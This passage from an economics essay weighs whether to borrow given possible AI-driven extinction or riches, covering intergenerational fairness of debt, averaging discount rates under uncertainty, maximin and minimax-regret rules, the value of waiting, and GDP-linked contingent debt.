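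The objection is that if the world survives, future taxpayers will have to repay the debt in full. Someone paying high taxes in 2056 would hardly be consoled by the one in five chance, back in 2026, that they would never live. A household that borrows this way at least takes the risk for itself. The pessimist in an earlier example, who saw an even chance of extinction, borrowed enough to consume $53,300 in the first year, leaving only $26,700 for the second if the world survived. If a government did this for a whole generation, one group of people would get the $53,300 and another would have to live on the $26,700.

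A similar disagreement appears in a footnote to Mankiw's 2022 essay. In earlier work, Mankiw and three other economists defined a person as someone born at a particular time and in a particular version of the future. Someone born into a depression is then a different person from anyone born into a boom, so gains in the boom can't compensate them. The alternative is to imagine that people before birth, not knowing which future they will enter, might accept higher taxes in a boom in return for help in a depression, as a form of insurance.

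Borrowing because of possible extinction doesn't offer later generations such a trade. If humanity survives, they repay the debt, and if it doesn't, they are never born. All of the benefit goes to people alive now, so even someone choosing before birth would have no reason to agree unless the government spent the money on something that also helped later generations. Today's children are an exception, because they may benefit from the spending now and pay the taxes later.

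Some philosophers doubt that people who may never exist can have claims on us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* discusses a version of this doubt in which our own decisions determine who will be born. A government can expect that, if humanity survives, there will be actual people with taxes to pay, without settling whether merely possible people have rights.

A later taxpayer's complaint doesn't rule out all borrowing, even if it counts in full. People alive today could also complain if their government kept them poor to protect successors who were very unlikely to exist. It seems reasonable for a government to consider the chance of extinction when deciding how much to borrow, but to refuse any debt that would leave survivors in poverty. A 1 or 2 percent chance of extinction is too small to justify much additional debt.

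Future taxpayers have the least reason to object to debt that pays for preventing extinction. Those who repay it may owe their lives to the spending, and all of them will at least have lived in a safer world. But they could still complain if the government had wasted the money, or if today's taxpayers could easily have paid.

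## How should riches and extinction be weighed together?

Each forecast about AI implies its own break-even interest rate. For someone unsure which forecast to believe, averaging the rates usually makes borrowing look much better than it is, because a few forecasts of enormous growth pull the average up.

### Averaging values instead of rates

For a 30-year loan with η = 2, pure time preference of 1 percent and no risk of extinction, the formula r = ρ + δ + ηg gives a break-even rate of 21 percent if the borrower's consumption grows by 10 percent a year, 5 percent if it grows by 2 percent, and 1 percent if it doesn't grow at all. If the three futures are equally likely, the average rate is 9 percent.

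The borrowing rule averages how much the borrower will miss each dollar of repayment. Compared with a dollar today, a dollar in 30 years is worth 0.002 in the boom, 0.22 with ordinary growth and 0.74 in stagnation, or 0.32 on average. That average corresponds to a break-even interest rate of 3.8 percent, compared with the 9 percent found by averaging the three scenarios' rates. If growth in the boom were 30 percent a year, the average of the rates would rise to 22 percent, but the break-even rate would still be 3.8 percent.

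Averaging interest rates doesn't work if extinction is possible. Someone certain that humanity will end before a loan falls due would accept any rate, so even a one-in-a-million chance of that future makes the average infinite. Averaging values avoids this problem because extinction counts as zero. A 10 percent chance that humanity ends within the 30 years lowers the average value from 0.32 to 0.29 and raises the break-even rate from 3.8 to 4.1 percent.

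Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, made the same point about environmental projects whose effects last for centuries. Suppose the right interest rate will turn out to be either 1 percent or 7 percent forever, with equal chances. This is what $1,000 in the future is worth today:

| Years until payment | Value at 1% | Value at 7% | Average value | Single rate that gives the average |
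|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $990 | $932 | $961 | 4.0% |
| 10 | $905 | $497 | $701 | 3.6% |
| 50 | $607 | $30 | $318 | 2.3% |
| 100 | $368 | $1 | $184 | 1.7% |
| 200 | $135 | $0 | $68 | 1.3% |

Over 50 years, the two possibilities are equivalent to a single discount rate of about 2.3 percent, below their average of 4 percent. The 1 percent future supplies 95 percent of the average present value at that horizon, because compounding at the higher rate shrinks the other future's value to almost nothing. Over longer periods, the effective rate falls further towards 1 percent.

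The same arithmetic applies to uncertainty about extinction. Suppose someone gives equal weight to two forecasts of the hazard, 5 percent a year and 0.1 percent a year. On a one-year loan, they should add roughly the average, 2.55 percentage points, to the break-even rate. On a 50-year loan they should add only about 1.3 points, because if people are still around to repay it, the lower forecast was probably right.

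Arrow, Cropper and colleagues (2014) explain in *Should Governments Use a Declining Discount Rate in Project Analysis?* that the effective rate falls only if the uncertainty lasts. If a new coin toss chose between 1 and 7 percent every year, high and low years would tend to cancel out, and the effective rate would stay near 4 percent over any time horizon. AI is probably more like the single toss, because an economy that has automated most of its research is unlikely to return to 2 percent growth the next year, and a worker whose profession has disappeared may not get it back.

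### Why the rich futures count for so little

The economist Christian Gollier proposed a rival to Weitzman's method, which was to average what a dollar invested today would be worth later. In 50 years a dollar grows to $1.65 at 1 percent and to $33.12 at 7 percent. The average is $17.38, which corresponds to an interest rate of 5.7 percent. Under this method the effective rate rises over time towards the highest possible rate. The same two possibilities therefore seemed to justify both 2.3 percent, using Weitzman's method, and 5.7 percent, using Gollier's.

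*How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (Gollier and Weitzman, 2009) showed that the two methods agree once each future is weighted in proportion to how much people there need the money. With η = 1, people in the 7 percent future consume 20 times as much after 50 years as people in the 1 percent future, so an extra dollar is worth a twentieth as much to them. Giving the $33.12 a twentieth of the weight of the $1.65 lowers the average to $3.14 and the interest rate to 2.3 percent. Weitzman's formula is exactly right in this case. For other values of η, the probabilities need adjusting, but the rate still falls towards the lowest possible one.

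The weighting also gives survivable disasters much more influence than their probability alone would. Arrow and colleagues report estimates that, with η = 2, the risk of events such as an economic collapse on the scale of the Great Depression, or a highly contagious virus that kills large numbers of people, lowers the discount rate by 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points. The 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction that Nicholas Stern assumed in a 2006 review of climate policy raises the rate by only 0.1 points. Someone who expects AI doom will use a much higher yearly chance of extinction than Stern's, but it would have to exceed 1 percent to cancel the effect of the survivable disasters.

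### Choosing without probabilities

Averaging requires probabilities, and published estimates of the chance of extinction differ enormously. Some decision rules don't use probabilities. Maximin picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best choice for a given future.

Suppose a household with an income of 100 can borrow 20, save 20 or do neither, all at zero interest. Its later income will be 1,000 if AI makes it rich, 105 with ordinary growth and 50 if it loses income. With η = 2 and the value of life that Jones used, consuming c is worth 7 − 100/c, and being dead is worth nothing. The table shows total wellbeing in both periods, with regret in brackets:

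| Choice | Extinction | Riches | Ordinary growth | Income loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow 20 | 6.17 (0) | 13.06 (0) | 11.99 (0.06) | 9.83 (1.49) | 1.49 |
| Hold steady | 6.00 (0.17) | 12.90 (0.16) | 12.05 (0) | 11.00 (0.32) | 0.32 |
| Save 20 | 5.75 (0.42) | 12.65 (0.41) | 11.95 (0.10) | 11.32 (0) | 0.42 |

Maximin, often seen as a rule for pessimists, recommends borrowing, because extinction is the worst result of every choice and borrowers at least enjoy themselves beforehand. If the household could choose any amount, maximin would recommend borrowing about 36. After an income loss, the household would then have 14 left to live on, the level at which life is barely worth living under the formula. The recommendation would be the same even if the chance of extinction were one in a billion. If the household excluded extinction from the possible outcomes, maximin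 would recommend saving, however unlikely the income loss was.

Minimax regret also ignores probabilities. Its recommendation to hold steady sounds more sensible, but it would give the same advice to someone who was almost certain to lose their job. Its advice can even depend on options that nobody should take. Suppose an insurer offers a policy that costs 35 now and pays 50 if the household's income halves. The policy is too expensive, and its largest regret (0.71) is worse than that of holding steady or saving. But it would be the best option to have chosen if income fell, so offering it raises the largest regret from holding steady to 0.46, and the rule now recommends saving. *Evaluating Choice Under Ignorance*, Gray's lecture slides on rational choice, compares eight rules and finds that only minimax regret has this defect.

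Treating all the futures as equally likely doesn't solve the problem either. With the four futures in the table, holding steady comes out best. If someone listed four ways for humanity to die out and four ways to get rich, and gave each the same chance, borrowing would come out best.

The most detailed use of minimax regret on a related problem is in climate policy. In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) combined six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1 to 7 percent, and found the cheapest policy for each of the 42 combinations. They then calculated how much each policy would cost if a different combination were true. Under all nine sets of cost assumptions they tried, the minimax-regret policy was one designed for a 2 percent discount rate.

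The method used by DeCanio and colleagues selected a low discount rate because mistakes cost the most when the future matters most. In their main example, doing nothing about emissions costs 0.8 percent of the present value of future world output at a discount rate of 5 percent, but 42 percent at a rate of 1 percent. The result therefore depends on which rates are considered. They left out zero because their equations have no solution at that rate.

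They also suggest that minimax regret could help people with different values agree, since it limits how bad a policy can look from anyone's point of view. That is a better argument for a government than for a household. Arrow and colleagues caution that disagreement about ethics is different from uncertainty about the economy. If two experts disagree about growth, at least one is wrong and combining their forecasts may reduce the error, but there may be no error to reduce when citizens disagree about what we owe future generations.

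Most people have a rough sense of the probabilities, and that may be enough to decide. In the table, borrowing 20 beats holding steady only if extinction and riches together are at least seven times as likely as income loss. Saving 20 beats holding steady only if income loss is at least 23 percent likely. So a household that puts its chance of losing half its income between 5 and 20 percent, and the combined chance of extinction or riches below 35 percent, should hold steady, and it doesn't need an exact probability of extinction to decide this.

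### Policies that work in several futures

Dynan and colleagues found it too difficult to assign probabilities to their AI scenarios, so they end their paper by looking for policies that would be useful in several of them. None of the scenarios includes extinction.

One option is to revive and modernise Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for people who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. It paid for retraining, and it paid workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job half the difference in wages for up to two years. The programme has been closed to people who lost their jobs after June 2022. Research that Dynan and colleagues cite found that this wage insurance substantially raised employment and earnings in the short run. People will keep losing jobs to trade and older technologies, so a small new version would be useful even if AI changed little, and the government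 could expand it quickly if AI changed a lot.

Dynan and colleagues also suggest that the government start buying shares through a sovereign wealth fund, so that if AI moves income from workers to owners, the public would be among the owners. Buying the shares with borrowed money would be a leveraged bet on company profits, similar to one the Japanese government has made for decades. They think the risk would be limited if the purchases stayed small. But they warn that if budget forecasts counted the expected returns without allowing for risk, politicians might spend money that never arrived.

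Congress could also write the conditions for acting into law in advance. Help for workers might start automatically if unemployment stayed above a set level, and share purchases might start if capital's share of national income passed a threshold. Nobody would have to decide today how likely those events are. Choosing a good trigger is difficult, though, because unemployment also rises in ordinary recessions. Dynan and colleagues do not estimate what these forms of insurance would cost if the worst scenarios never happened, but they suspect it might not be much.

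A government could instead wait until the effects of AI are clear and then aim its policies at them. Dynan and colleagues note that when Chinese imports displaced American factory workers in the 2000s, much of the policy debate began only after the damage was entrenched. Waiting could be worse with AI, because people who had become very rich from it might be able to block the policies the government had waited to adopt.

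### What waiting is worth

A household that leaves its savings alone this year can still spend them next year, but it can't recover money it has already spent. Similarly, someone who uses up their credit on a holiday may have none left if they later lose their job.

Suppose a household can borrow only one more unit, and would have to repay it on the same date whether it borrowed now or next year. Spending the unit now is worth 1. Let x be the chance that extinction or tenfold riches arrive within the year, and q the chance that the household's income halves. With η = 2, the unit will be worth 4 next year if income has halved, almost nothing after either AI extreme, and 1 otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth about

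4q + (1 − x − q) = 1 + 3q − x

The household should wait as long as x is less than three times q. If it has a 5 percent chance of losing half its income, the AI extremes would have to be more than 15 percent likely within the year to justify spending now. An even chance of an extreme within five years (about 13 percent a year) falls short of that threshold, but an even chance within four years (about 16 percent a year) exceeds it. People who mind poverty less have less reason to wait. With η = 1, for example, an even chance of extinction within about 13 years would justify spending the unit now.

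Short timelines also weaken the case for waiting when an opportunity will expire. Parents who want to travel with their children can't put it off for ten years, whatever happens with AI, and safety research also has a deadline.

Someone who waits may also lose the chance to borrow cheaply. Lenders may charge much more once they too expect explosive growth, and they may refuse to lend to someone who has been laid off.

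A household worried about this could take out a long fixed-rate loan now and keep the money in the bank. If the loan costs three percentage points more than the savings earn, each unit costs 0.03 a year to hold. In a year when income halves, the unit is worth 4 instead of 1. If the household would have no other credit and expects its income to recover before the loan falls due, the loan is worth taking when the yearly chance of such a loss is above about 1 percent. This works only if the household doesn't spend the money in the meantime.

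### Debt that depends on what happens

Ordinary loans are dangerous mainly because the borrower owes the same amount whether rich or poor. Contingent debt avoids this by making repayment depend on what happens. For example, a government could issue GDP-linked bonds, which pay more if the economy grows faster.

Suppose a household sees a 20 percent chance of tenfold riches, and promises to repay a loan only in that future. With η = 2, a unit will then be worth 0.01, so each unit it promises costs it 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 today. It would promise up to 500 units in return for one unit now. (That ratio holds only for a very small loan. To borrow one full unit on those terms, the household would have to give up half of its future income of 1,000.)

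A lender who has the same forecast and would also be ten times richer values those 500 units at exactly one unit today. The lender would refuse anything less than 500, so no price benefits both sides. If AI made everybody equally rich, nobody could profitably sell a share of the abundance in advance.

Trade becomes possible if AI makes some people rich and leaves others behind. A worker whose income would stay at 100 during the boom values a unit in that future at 1, and would lend one unit today for any repayment above 5 in the boom. If AI would halve the worker's income, a repayment of 1.25 is enough. If each unit borrowed requires a repayment of 50, the household should borrow about 13 and promise about 640, which would leave it with 360 in the boom. A worker with a steady income of 100 should lend only about 4, so funding the loan would take about three workers. Because the household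 owes nothing in any other future, even someone who should refuse an ordinary interest-free loan, for fear of losing income, could safely accept this one. The arrangement is similar to an owner selling AI shares to people who need a hedge.

Charities could also lend. If a foundation helps people who would stay poor through an AI boom, money would still be useful to them then, so the foundation could gain by lending now in return for a large repayment later.

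When a debt falls due only in a boom, someone who doubts the boom should borrow from someone who expects it. A sceptic who gives the boom a 2 percent chance would promise up to 5,000 units for one unit now, while a believer who gives it a 20 percent chance would lend one unit for any promise above 500. This reverses the pattern in ordinary loans, where someone who expects riches borrows from someone who doesn't. A believer who wants to spend more today will usually find a better deal in an ordinary loan at a low fixed rate.

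For a government, the benefit could be large. In the earlier example, it borrowed $1 per citizen and taxpayers repaid the debt after 30 years. The next table compares that loan with a GDP-linked one that has the same average repayment, $2.07:

| Future | Probability | Ordinary debt: owed | Pain of repaying | GDP-linked debt: owed | Pain of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI boom | 20% | $3.24 | 0.10 | $4.86 | 0.15 |
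| Ordinary growth | 60% | $1.56 | 0.48 | $1.53 | 0.47 |
| Stagnation | 15% | $2.43 | 1.80 | $0.98 | 0.73 |
| Decline | 5% | $2.43 | 3.70 | $0.68 | 1.04 |

Linking the debt to GDP lowers the expected pain from 0.76 to 0.47, mostly by helping taxpayers when the economy does badly. But lenders would lose money in those same futures. If their incomes rose and fell with the same economy, they would demand about 60 percent more on average, and taxpayers would be no better off than with ordinary debt. The government would get a better price from foreign investors whose incomes don't depend on its economy, or from workers who expect an AI boom to leave them behind. But if AI raised growth everywhere, foreign investors would be richer too and would want these bonds less.

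Contingent debt also has to be enforceable. A borrower who owes 50 times the original loan has a strong reason to move abroad or challenge the contract in court, and a lender whose wealth did not grow with the boom may not be able to afford the lawyers.

A household would also need to tie repayment to its own income rather than to GDP. GDP is easier to measure, but it could soar while the household's wages fell. The household that promised to repay 640 units in a boom would then owe that amount on an income of 50.
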